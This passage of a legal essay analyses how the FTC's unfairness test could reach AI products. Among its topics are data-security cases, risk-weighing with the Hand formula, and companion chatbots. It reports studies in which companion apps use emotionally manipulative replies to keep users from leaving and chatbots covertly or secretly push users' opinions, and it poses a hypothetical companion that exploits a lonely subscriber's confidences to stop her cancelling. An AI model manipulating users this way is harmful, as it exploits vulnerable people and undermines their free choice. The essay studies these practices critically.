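The case of LabMD, a company that tested samples for cancer, raised that question directly. In 2005 somebody installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager's shared folder later held a 1,718-page file on 9,300 patients, with their names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and laboratory test codes. Anyone on the file-sharing network could download it, and two to five million people were logged in at any time.

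In February 2008 Tiversa, a data security firm, downloaded the file and then tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that Tiversa was the only outsider known to have downloaded the file, which it shared with an academic researcher. Nobody proved that anyone had misused the data.

The FTC's administrative law judge, Michael Chappell, dismissed the case in 2015. He gave "likely" its ordinary meaning, which the law firm Alston & Bird quotes as "reasonably to be believed or expected". Under that reading, an injury has to be probable, not merely possible.

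The commissioners reversed him in 2016. They held that a "significant risk" is enough and, in WilmerHale's summary, that a practice can be unfair even if injury is improbable, so long as the potential injury is large. They cited International Harvester for this. They did not strictly need so broad a rule, because they also found that the likelihood and magnitude of harm were both high and that disclosing medical information was itself an injury.

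The Eleventh Circuit suspended the order later that year and sided with Chappell on this point, at least for the time being. The judges doubted that "likely" could cover something with a low likelihood. But they were deciding only whether LabMD had a serious enough argument to justify a delay, which HealthBlawg (2016), a blog on health law, called a "very narrow procedural posture".

The ordinary meaning of "likely" supports Chappell and the court. If a grave enough injury could qualify however improbable it was, "likely" would add nothing to "substantial". The FTC's best reply is that Congress was writing the 1980 policy statement into law, and the statement covers significant risks. But Congress had the statement's wording available and chose "likely" instead.

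A strict reading would limit the FTC less than it might seem. The tractor case passes easily if the question is whether the practice was likely to injure *someone*, because each of the 1.3 million tractors was a separate chance for an accident. In LabMD, by contrast, most of the risk to the 9,300 patients depended on one event, an identity thief finding the file. If that did not happen, they would all be safe. The choice between "probable" and "significant risk" therefore matters most when a single unlikely event would hurt many people at once.

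### D-Link

The FTC's next setback was its case against D-Link, a maker of routers and internet-connected cameras. The agency sued in January 2017 over security flaws that included login details built permanently into the cameras' software. In September, James Donato, a federal judge in California, dismissed the unfairness count because the FTC had not identified anyone whose information had been accessed or misused. In his view, it had alleged only that injury was possible. Dissenting commissioners later objected that the harm alleged in the case against Rytr, an AI writing tool, was similarly speculative.

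Donato also suggested that people who pay for a secure camera and get an insecure one have arguably lost money already, and that the loss could be substantial across many buyers. The FTC would then not have to predict any break-ins. Ohlhausen reasoned similarly about TRENDnet's cameras, counting their buyers as having lost the use of a product. The FTC did not revive its unfairness claim against D-Link, though, and the company settled the rest of the case in 2019.

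The same argument could work for an AI product that buyers reasonably expected to be safe. It would do little for people who use a free chatbot or for anyone hurt by a product they never bought.

### The Eleventh Circuit's final ruling

In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit could have settled what "likely" means but did not. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, and threw out the FTC's order because it was too vague to enforce.

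The order required a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Judge Gerald Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had left out some measure, which he called *x*. In his example, the FTC's expert testifies that any reasonable program includes *x*, LabMD's expert disagrees, and the judge can't tell from the order which of them is right. If the judge sides with the FTC, the agency can come back for *y* and then *z*, until the court is running the company. Tjoflat thought that a narrow order, such as one to stop employees installing unauthorized programs, might have been easy to enforce. *Appeals Court Curbs FTC’s Enforcement of Security Standards* (2018), on Eric Goldman's blog, therefore calls the decision "fairly narrow". But the decision also makes it harder to draft orders for AI, because engineers have few settled standards that an order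 could specify.

The Eleventh Circuit's opinion could have a broader effect because it says a practice is unfair only if it also violates a well-established policy found in the Constitution, statutes or the common law. This is a possible reading of section 45(n). The Third Circuit had already observed that Congress barred the FTC from acting "unless" the three conditions are met, but did not say that meeting them is enough.

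But the Eleventh Circuit took its extra requirement from the 1980 policy statement, which does not support it. The FTC said there that a policy must be clear and well established only when the agency relies heavily on it to prove its case. It also said that a lack of established policy does not necessarily stop it from acting on strong evidence of net injury. The requirement also fits poorly with the 1994 rule that public policy may not be a primary basis for finding a practice unfair. The court did not need the requirement to reach its result, because it went on to assume that LabMD had broken the law.

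In LabMD's case, the judges thought the established law the FTC had in mind was negligence. Negligence law would cover most careless conduct by an AI company, but it compensates people for an injury that has already happened. The definition the court quoted begins with the invasion of somebody's interest. A company whose product has not yet hurt anyone could therefore argue that no established law supports the FTC's case, even though Congress expressly covered injury that is only likely.

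### Putting numbers on the risk

Negligence does offer a well-known way to weigh a risk against the cost of avoiding it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He called the burden of a precaution B, the probability of an accident P and the resulting loss L. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, it is negligent to omit the precaution if

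B < P × L

The Third Circuit's inquiry in Wyndham is nearly the same as the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) times its size (L). In Wyndham, P × L is the expected harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and B is the safeguard's cost to consumers.

Suppose a company stores the card details of a million customers, and a breach would cost each of them $20, slightly more than the $17 per person in fraud losses that the FTC alleged in its case against Wyndham. A breach would do $20 million of harm. If the chance of one is 5% a year, the expected harm is $1 million a year.

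Encrypting the card details would cost $200,000 a year and reduce the chance of a harmful breach from 5% to 1%. That would prevent 4% of $20 million, or $800,000 a year in expected harm, which is four times the cost, so leaving the details unencrypted fails the test. A further measure might cost $500,000 a year and reduce the chance from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent only another $100,000 a year in expected harm, so the company can leave it out. The test weighs the cost of each safeguard against the harm that safeguard would prevent, not the total harm that might occur.

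Hand's formula has no minimum for P, so even a small probability is multiplied by the loss. Section 45(n) does have a minimum if "likely" means probable. A 5% chance of a breach is not probable, so the FTC would lose regardless of the price of encryption. The FTC could answer that the practice continues from year to year, and that at 5% a year, a breach becomes more likely than not within fourteen years. But the statute does not set a period over which to add up the risk, and fourteen years is a long time to predict the state of any company's computer system.

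### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation is harder for a new AI model because often nobody knows P. Suppose a million people will use a new model to ask about their medicines, and its developers worry that it will occasionally recommend a dangerous dose. Each poisoning would do $1 million of harm. A filter would prevent 80% of poisonings and cost users $4 million a year, including the value of the good answers it would block by mistake. The developers' estimates of the risk range from one poisoning a year per 10 million users to one per 10,000.

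| Poisonings per user per year | Expected poisonings a year | Harm the filter prevents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | $80,000 |
| 1 in 316,000 | about 3 | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | $4 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50 | $40 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $80 million |

The filter breaks even at a rate of 1 in 200,000, well inside the range of estimates. If a judge gives the two extreme estimates equal weight, the average is about 1 in 20,000, and the filter prevents harm worth ten times its cost. If the judge instead takes the midpoint in orders of magnitude, the rate is about 1 in 316,000, and the filter costs more than the harm it prevents. Neither method is obviously wrong, and the outcome of the case depends on which one the judge uses.

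The FTC could show that harm is "likely" in this example, except near the bottom of the range. At 1 in 316,000, the chance of at least one poisoning in the first year is about 96%, which should satisfy even Chappell, but the FTC would lose at that rate because of the cost of prevention. For an AI risk that resembles LabMD's file, the difficulty would be showing that harm is likely. If a thief could steal every user's conversations at once, or a single misuse could do enormous damage, the expected harm may far exceed the cost of prevention even though the event is improbable. Catastrophic risks are the most extreme cases of this problem.

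The FTC has to prove its case, so ignorance about the probability of harm (P) generally helps the company. This gives companies an incentive not to test their products. Bailey pointed to a 1964 report in which Harvester's own engineers called the pressure in the fuel tanks "a definite safety hazard", and such documents helped show that the company had known of the danger. A developer that never tests its model will have no such report. It can still be liable once people are hurt, because section 45(n) does not require knowledge or intent, but before then the FTC has much less evidence.

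The FTC could get around this by treating testing as the missing safeguard. Suppose a $200,000 trial would show which end of the range is right. Releasing the model without the filter when the risk is high costs a net $76 million a year, and installing the filter when the risk is low wastes almost $4 million, so the trial costs far less than either mistake. The FTC could then argue that the unfair practice is releasing the model untested. The 1980 statement gives this argument some support, because it lists sellers who "fail to generate critical price or performance data" among those who obstruct consumers' choices. The FTC would still have to persuade a judge like Donato that skipping the trial is likely to injure someone, which would take some evidence about the model itself.

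The 1984 opinion allows indirect evidence for this purpose. For an AI model, this evidence might include dangerous answers in outside tests or accidents involving an earlier version. The developer would reply that the new version is a different product. That reply would be strong if the developer had retrained the model on better medical data and retested it, but weak if it had only made the model faster.

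## Avoidable harm and manipulation by AI

Under section 45(n), a substantial and likely injury makes a practice unfair only if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. This requirement was easy for the FTC to meet in the data security cases, since a hotel guest has no way to inspect the hotel's network. It is harder to meet for manipulation, because the manipulated person takes part in the harm by clicking the button, staying in the conversation or continuing to pay.

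The usual definition of avoidable harm comes from a 1988 Eleventh Circuit ruling against Orkin, a pest control company that had raised the annual fee on more than 200,000 termite guarantees. Consumers can avoid an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to escape it, or if they know how to undo the damage afterwards. Orkin's customers had no reason to expect an increase, because their contracts promised a fixed fee. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit applied the same test in a private suit under California law, brought by a man who objected to his credit card's annual fee. He lost because he had accepted the terms without reading them and could have closed the account within ninety days for a refund.

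### Loan terms nobody could shop for

A 1984 FTC rule banned several terms from consumer loan contracts. One let a lender seize household goods that the loan had not paid for, including the borrower's linens and wedding rings. Another let a lender collect wages directly from the borrower's employer without going to court. A lenders' association and a South Carolina state agency challenged the rule in *American Financial Services Association v. FTC*, and Judge Patricia Wald (1985) upheld it for the D.C. Circuit.

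The borrowers had signed these contracts, and the lenders argued that the FTC could step in only if a seller had used deceit or coercion or had withheld important information. Wald refused to limit the agency this way, because the FTC had shown that borrowers could not in practice shop for better terms. Lenders offered standard forms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and lenders of the same type in the same area used nearly identical ones. The terms were in fine print and technical language. Asking what would happen on default made lenders wary, and some would not hand over the contract until the borrower was ready to sign.

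Lenders had little reason to compete on these terms either. A lender offering milder terms would have had to pay to educate borrowers about them, and would have attracted the people most likely to default. Borrowers couldn't protect themselves by always paying on time, because most defaults resulted from events beyond their control.

On this reasoning, a seller can act unfairly by exploiting an obstacle to free choice that it did not create. This is the broader of the two readings of "unavoidable" that Beales and Herrine dispute. But Wald agreed with the lenders that the FTC may not intervene just because it thinks the market is failing to produce the "best deal". She also deferred to the agency under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a new court would interpret the statute more independently. Still, when Congress wrote the test into law nine years after her decision,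 it did not add a requirement of deceit or coercion.

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They resemble the loans in that hardly anyone choosing an app compares how its characters will react when a user tries to leave, and new users can't tell how attached they will become. But an app user can usually just close the app, whereas the borrowers had no better contract to sign.

### Screens that trick and obstruct

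The FTC has more experience with software that makes harm hard to avoid. In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over its payment screens. The FTC alleged that a single button press could charge a player who was only waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Epic also locked the accounts of players who disputed charges with their card companies, so they lost access to everything they had already bought. The FTC charged both practices as unfair. Players don't expect to make a purchase from a loading screen, and disputing a charge is a poor remedy if it means losing the whole account.

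In a parallel suit that is closer to the problem of chatbots, the FTC alleged that Epic had left live voice and text chat on by default, so that children met strangers who bullied and harassed them. Epic had added a control to turn voice chat off but, according to the FTC, had made it hard to find. The agency called the default settings unfair because, in its view, a setting people are unlikely to find does not make an injury avoidable. Epic settled this suit too, so no court ruled on that theory.

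In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how much a screen's design can change what people do. They offered a dubious identity theft protection plan to nearly 2,000 American adults, who believed the choice was real. One group could accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw a recommended "accept" button beside a vague one for other options, and anyone who wanted to decline then had to state that they did not want to protect their data; 25.8% accepted. A third group also had to sit through several screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second wait, and 41.9% accepted. Charging a much higher price made no detectable difference. People with less education were more susceptible to the milder version, which, unlike the aggressive one, provoked little anger.

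The comparison with a control group is very useful for measuring injury. About 14 in every 100 people in the second group bought the plan because of the screens, even if nobody can say which 14. The comparison is less conclusive about avoidability, since everyone in the experiment could have declined, and a good advertisement might also double sales. The FTC would have to explain how these screens differ from such an advertisement. The best explanation is that most of the added steps gave people no information about the plan and only made refusing slower or more embarrassing.

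### Persuasion, pressure, weakness and stealth

People use "manipulation" for several kinds of influence, and the unfairness test applies differently to each. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Someone who buys a bicycle because a chatbot argued well for cycling could have said no, and probably wasn't injured. If the reasons were false, the FTC has a deception case and doesn't need to prove unfairness.

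Pressure works by making refusal unpleasant or tiresome. The injury is lost money or time, and whether it is avoidable depends on how hard it is to keep refusing. A single "Are you sure?" screen takes almost no effort to dismiss, but twenty of them, or a threat to delete a user's saved conversations, might make the injury unavoidable in practice.

Other sellers look for people whose judgment is already weak. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) that companies that deal with customers through software can find out when each customer is vulnerable and sell to them at that moment. He cited marketing research that identified the times of the week when women feel least attractive, so that cosmetics companies could advertise then. That research treated all women alike, but software could identify such times for each person.

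Calo's theory fits *American Financial Services* well, because the seller takes advantage of an obstacle it did not create. The 1980 policy statement also supports the theory, since it lists "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers" as something that can make a practice unfair. But the FTC's example was the sale of fraudulent cures to cancer patients, which involves a lie. Nobody knows whether a well-timed true statement would be enough to make a practice unfair.

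The evidence that personal tailoring makes AI more persuasive is also mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one experiment in which messages a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better, and a larger one in which personalization added little. The sellers Calo describes may persuade people nearly as well with a good general argument as with a tailored one.

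In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decision, usually by exploiting a weakness. Unlike a coerced person, who knows what is happening and has no acceptable alternative, a manipulated person has alternatives but does not see what is influencing the choice between them.

Consumers can't guard against influence they can't see, but they may still be able to avoid the *injury*, which is what the FTC must consider under section 45(n). A shopper who doesn't know why an advertisement appeared at a low moment can still read the price and close the page. The theory also treats the loss of autonomy (a person's control over her own decisions) as the main wrong, while the FTC has to find an injury. Covert influence will therefore usually not qualify as unfair unless it also leads to a loss of money, health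 or privacy.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and extras, so their makers gain when conversations last longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to end a conversation. On each of six popular apps, they ran 200 conversations in which a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

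On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one tactic that the researchers classed as manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Some of the replies are alarming, such as a character grabbing the user by the arm, but the most common kind was a remark like "You're leaving already?", which friends often say to each other. The total is therefore higher than the share of replies a court would find troubling.

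The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes and say goodbye. People who received a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The most effective was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which kept people for 98 seconds and raised the number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.6. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them people restated their wish to leave.

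These people could leave, since an "End Conversation" button appeared as soon as the chatbot replied. The injury was also tiny. The extra 82 seconds would total nearly 23,000 hours over a million goodbyes, and the FTC can add up small harms. But the agency has counted lost time mainly where victims spent it repairing damage, such as identity theft, and a minute and a half spent satisfying curiosity is hard to put in that category.

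In their last experiment, which matters more for the law, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people the same replies and asked how they would respond to a company that used them. On a 100-point scale of whether the company deserved to be sued, the arm-grabbing reply scored 37 and the neutral farewell 17. The curiosity hook, the most effective tactic, also scored 17, although people rated it more manipulative than the neutral farewell. So the company lost no goodwill by using it. The FTC normally relies on customers to punish bad sellers by leaving, but people showed no sign of wanting to leave over this tactic.

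### What the persuasion experiments measured

Researchers have studied opinion change much more thoroughly than delayed goodbyes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with human experts, draws on 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

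The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The models argued openly, which looks like persuasion in Simon's sense. But participants largely could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the inaccurate ones were about as persuasive. The right to inspect a reason and reject it protects people less when they receive three dozen reasons in a quarter of an hour.

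Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to an AI model gave 21.3 pence more. The result comes closer to consumer injury because people gave up money. But they gave it knowingly, to a real charity, and could have kept it by doing nothing.

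Covert persuasion changed opinions much less than open persuasion in the one long field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

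This result counts against the view that stealth makes AI influence powerful. It doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument, because a covert chatbot has to wait for the subject to arise and may get few chances to argue. Users can avoid an openly persuasive chatbot, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out, so the stronger kind of influence is also easier to escape.

Avoiding manipulation by a chatbot depends on knowing what the chatbot is for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults used the same persuasive chatbot, and only the information they were given about it varied. Support for the policy it promoted rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. Almost everyone in both groups knew they were talking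 to a machine, so the label gave them no new information. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive aim, and their support rose by only 6.3 points.

This suggests that, under the unfairness test, consumers' knowledge that they were dealing with an AI is weak evidence that they had reason to anticipate the harm. Knowing the AI's purpose seems to matter more. Other research is mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It found no detectable loss of effect when people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, although its margin of error allowed for a drop of about six points. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and were persuaded more, than people who thought the same replies came from a human.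 Those who thought it was an AI saw little point in arguing with something that could not change its mind.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that this persuasive power has any effect outside experiments. Laboratory results alone may therefore not be enough to show that a persuasive product is likely to injure anyone.

### Why a changed opinion may not be an injury

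If the FTC could prove that a chatbot had secretly turned a million people against a tax, it would still have trouble identifying their injury. None of them would have lost money or become ill. Some may have moved from a mistaken view to a correct one, so to count the change as harm, the FTC would have to say which view of the tax was right. A court seems very unlikely to let a consumer protection agency do that, and the First Amendment would give the company a strong defense.

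One could argue that the interference itself is the injury, whatever view people end up with. Judge Winmill's reasoning about privacy in the Kochava case could support this argument, since he defined injury as the invasion of a legally protected interest. But he could point to torts and statutes that protect privacy, while American law protects no general interest in forming one's opinions free of hidden influence. The nearest equivalent is the doctrine of undue influence, which lets courts set aside contracts and wills, but it protects people's property. A judge would have to go much further than Winmill did to accept the argument.

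The analysis changes when the opinion leads to a loss, because the loss is then the injury and the change of mind is only how it came about. For example, a chatbot might convince a diabetic that insulin is unnecessary, and she harms her health by stopping it, or it might persuade a man to move his pension into a worthless fund, and he loses the pension.

### Companion chatbots and minors

The cases about children involve much graver injuries than a few wasted minutes. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, drew a boy into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and contributed to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

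It is also easier to argue that a harm was not reasonably avoidable when the person harmed is a child rather than an adult. A child has little reason to expect that a friendly character will encourage self-harm. A free app gives parents no purchase to refuse, so the standard objection to the FTC's rule on children's advertising, that parents do the buying, does not apply. Parents can still forbid the app, but only if they know what happens on it, and the conversations are private.

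The FTC has taken two steps, but neither has produced a ruling. In one, it referred a complaint about My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app Snapchat, to the Justice Department in January 2025. The FTC said the complaint concerned "risks and harms to young users" but never published it. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, objected that the complaint rested on a misreading of the law and conflicted with the First Amendment. He became chairman days later, and no filing by the Justice Department is publicly known.

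In September 2025 the FTC under Ferguson ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such orders gather information for a study and are not accusations of wrongdoing. These studies can take years. The FTC's report on social media and video streaming came out almost four years after the orders for it.

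States have gone further. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its founders. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of marketing the product as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material. Some of its chatbots were modeled on characters from Paw Patrol and Sesame Street, and others called themselves therapists. The state is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation. If the allegation about marketing is true, it helps show that users could not reasonably have avoided the harm, as well as that the company deceived them, because a parent who has read that an app is safe has less reason to check it.

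Several other states had been investigating since the 2024 lawsuit. They identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In 2025, the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations, but the states say minors could get around the restrictions and a new owner could reverse them.

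Character Technologies' bankruptcy may now decide much of this. The company filed in October 2026, after multiple lawsuits by families whose teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, except those that governments bring to enforce their laws. Kentucky can probably continue its lawsuit, though it would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

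The company's assets include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of these records before an auction planned for December 1. Children who told a chatbot about self-harm could not have foreseen an auction, and the states say the proposed terms would not require a buyer to honor requests to delete the data.

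The families' lawsuits have led to settlements but set little legal precedent. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. California has passed a statute on companion chatbots that lets individuals sue, so courts there may be able to decide cases without considering whether the harm was reasonably avoidable.

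### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and has the same harm requirement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

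Article 5 has no equivalent of reasonable avoidability. A regulator must prove that the technique impaired people's decisions, but the company can't defend itself by arguing that a more careful user would have resisted. Article 5 also doesn't require weighing benefits. Both differences make the European ban easier to use against products like those De Freitas and colleagues studied.

The requirement of significant harm narrows the gap between Article 5 and section 45(n). A claim over a delayed goodbye would fail under both because the harm is too small, and so, probably, would a claim over a changed opinion about a tax. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is also narrower than it looks. People of any age or income can be lonely, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines place loneliness under the general ban on manipulation.

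Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modeled their AI label on that duty, and the label did not reduce persuasion. They suggest that companies should also have to disclose a chatbot's objective. Section 5 has no general duty of this kind, but a company that gave such a notice would find it easier to argue that users could have foreseen the influence and avoided its effects.

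### A companion that argues against cancellation

Suppose an app charges $20 a month for an AI companion, and its records show which subscribers have few friends and talk to it late at night. When one of them asks to cancel, the companion replies that it will miss her, reminds her of the night she said nobody else listens, and asks her to stay until the weekend. She stays and pays for three more months.

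Her distress would not ordinarily count as substantial injury, so the FTC would start with the financial harm. Suppose 10,000 people a month try to cancel. The company's own tests show that 10% change their minds after a plain confirmation screen and 30% after the companion's appeal, so the appeal keeps 2,000 people. Some of them will be glad they stayed, but if 1,200 later say they had wanted to leave, and each paid $60 for three extra months, the injury is $72,000 for each month's cancellation attempts, or $864,000 over a year. That is clearly substantial, and unlike most estimates of manipulation, it is based on the company's own comparison.

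Whether the subscribers could reasonably have avoided paying depends mostly on how they can cancel. If they can cancel only by convincing the companion, the FTC should win, because this is obstruction, which the agency has pursued before. It accused Amazon of making customers work through a long series of pages to leave Prime, and Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in 2025. A 2010 federal law also requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, so the FTC might not need the unfairness test at all.

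If a working "cancel" button stays on the screen, the company has the stronger argument for most adults. The subscriber knows the price, knows that she wanted to leave and can see how to do it. The company would compare her to the man with the credit card, who had ninety days to change his mind. The FTC would reply with *American Financial Services* and its phrase about highly susceptible purchasers. It would argue that loneliness is an obstacle to her free choice and that the company knowingly takes advantage of it, using records that no door-to-door salesman had. But she has a visible way to avoid the harm, unlike the borrowers in that case, who could not have found a better contract. A court would probably want proof that the appeal defeats people who are determined to leave, for instance that many of them tried to cancel repeatedly before they succeeded.

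The FTC's chances are best against a design between these two, in which the cancel button exists but pressing it first opens a conversation with the companion. Each time a subscriber tries to leave, the software uses what she has confided to choose the appeal most likely to keep her. The company has then made leaving harder for the people it has identified as least able to leave. Under Wald's reasoning that should be enough, although no court has applied her reasoning to people who are lonely rather than badly informed.

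In any version of the case where the injury is unavoidable, the benefits would not outweigh it. Companionship is a real benefit, but the company could let people cancel and still provide it to those who stay. A cheaper plan or a reminder of unused features could help a subscriber who is undecided, and the company could offer either without quoting what she had confided.

If an AI companion falsely tells a user that it will suffer or be erased if she leaves, the FTC can charge deception without having to prove that she could not reasonably have avoided the harm.

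## Benefits, and tools that others misuse

Under section 45(n), a practice that causes substantial injury consumers could not reasonably avoid can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm. Benefits hardly mattered in Holland Furnace, because leaving a furnace in pieces helps nobody, but they matter a great deal for AI products. Most of these products help most of their users, and the injured person is often a stranger whom a user has targeted.

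### What counts as a benefit

Only benefits to consumers or competition count, so a company's profit is not enough by itself, but savings it passes on to customers do count. The FTC's 1980 example was a seller who does not give buyers complex technical data. Buyers may choose less well, but they may also pay less, so the agency would look at the net effect.

The FTC also said it would consider the drawbacks of a remedy, including the burden on the company, extra paperwork, restrictions on the flow of information and weaker incentives to innovate. Congress did not copy this list into the 1994 statute, but most of it still fits the statute's test, since consumers lose out when a remedy raises prices or keeps a good product off the market. A company that argues a remedy would reduce innovation should have to offer evidence, just as the FTC needs more than speculation to act on a harm.

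A remedy can also do good beyond the case itself. In 1975 the FTC gave people who bought defective goods on credit the right to hold the defect against the lender. It expected lenders to become more careful about which sellers they financed, and it expected the gains to exceed the rule's cost to lenders and sellers. The same argument applies to software. If it would cost a company less than it would cost the victims or the police to stop the company's users from hurting people, that is a reason to make the company responsible.

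### The feature or the whole product

In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle an FTC case about in-app purchases. After an account holder typed a password, anyone holding the device could buy things for fifteen minutes without typing it again. Many parents did not know this, and their children ran up charges. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to bill the parents without their informed consent.

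Joshua Wright, an economist, was the only commissioner to vote against the case. According to TechFreedom's *First Apple, Now Amazon*, he argued that the design had "substantial benefits" for people who do not want to enter a password for every purchase. In remarks quoted in The Hill's *FTC Republican*, he also said that the charges affected "a minuscule percentage of total Apple consumers" and that a forced redesign would make the platform worse for some other customers.

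Ohlhausen, who voted for the case, replied in a 2015 essay that the FTC weighs only the benefits of the practice it is challenging. In International Harvester, the agency compared the burns with the cost of a warning and did not count the usefulness of tractors. For Apple, this meant asking what customers would lose if the company told them about the fifteen minutes.

In 2016, a federal judge in Seattle took much the same view in a similar case against Amazon. He saw no conflict between a smooth shopping experience and asking for consent before a charge. Critics objected, including the Washington Legal Foundation in *Court's FTC v. Amazon Decision Endorses Agency's Disregard for Economic Analysis* (2016).

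Ohlhausen's approach makes more sense. Suppose an AI image editor is worth $500 million a year to its users, and one of its features is worth $2 million but does $30 million of harm. If a court weighs the whole product, the company wins easily and could keep adding harmful features for years before the total harm exceeded the product's benefits. If the court weighs only the feature, the company loses, but it can remove the feature and users keep nearly all of the $500 million in value.

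Wright still has a point about the other users. If removing a feature makes the rest of the product slower or more annoying, that loss belongs in the comparison even if none of those users was ever at risk. The FTC can also describe a practice so narrowly that it appears to have no benefits. For example, nobody benefits from "generating false reviews", but that doesn't show that a tool that writes both true and false reviews has no benefits. The safest method is to compare the product with the version that the company could have sold instead, and count everything that would change for consumers.

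### Qchex and other people's bank accounts

From 2000 to 2006, the website Qchex let people create checks. A user entered the details of a bank account, and Qchex either mailed the payee a check or emailed one for the payee to print. For most of that time, Qchex did not verify that the user controlled the account. It eventually froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the total value of checks drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC.

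Neovi, the company behind Qchex, argued that its users had created the checks. Judge Margaret McKeown (2010), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*, replied that by this logic a publisher does not make books, because it needs authors. A company causes injury under Section 5 if its practices "facilitate, or contribute to" someone else's scheme and the injury is a predictable consequence. The FTC did not have to prove actual knowledge of the fraud, though it had plenty of evidence that Neovi knew. Qchex had received thousands of phone complaints, and its president testified that he had expected fraud from the beginning.

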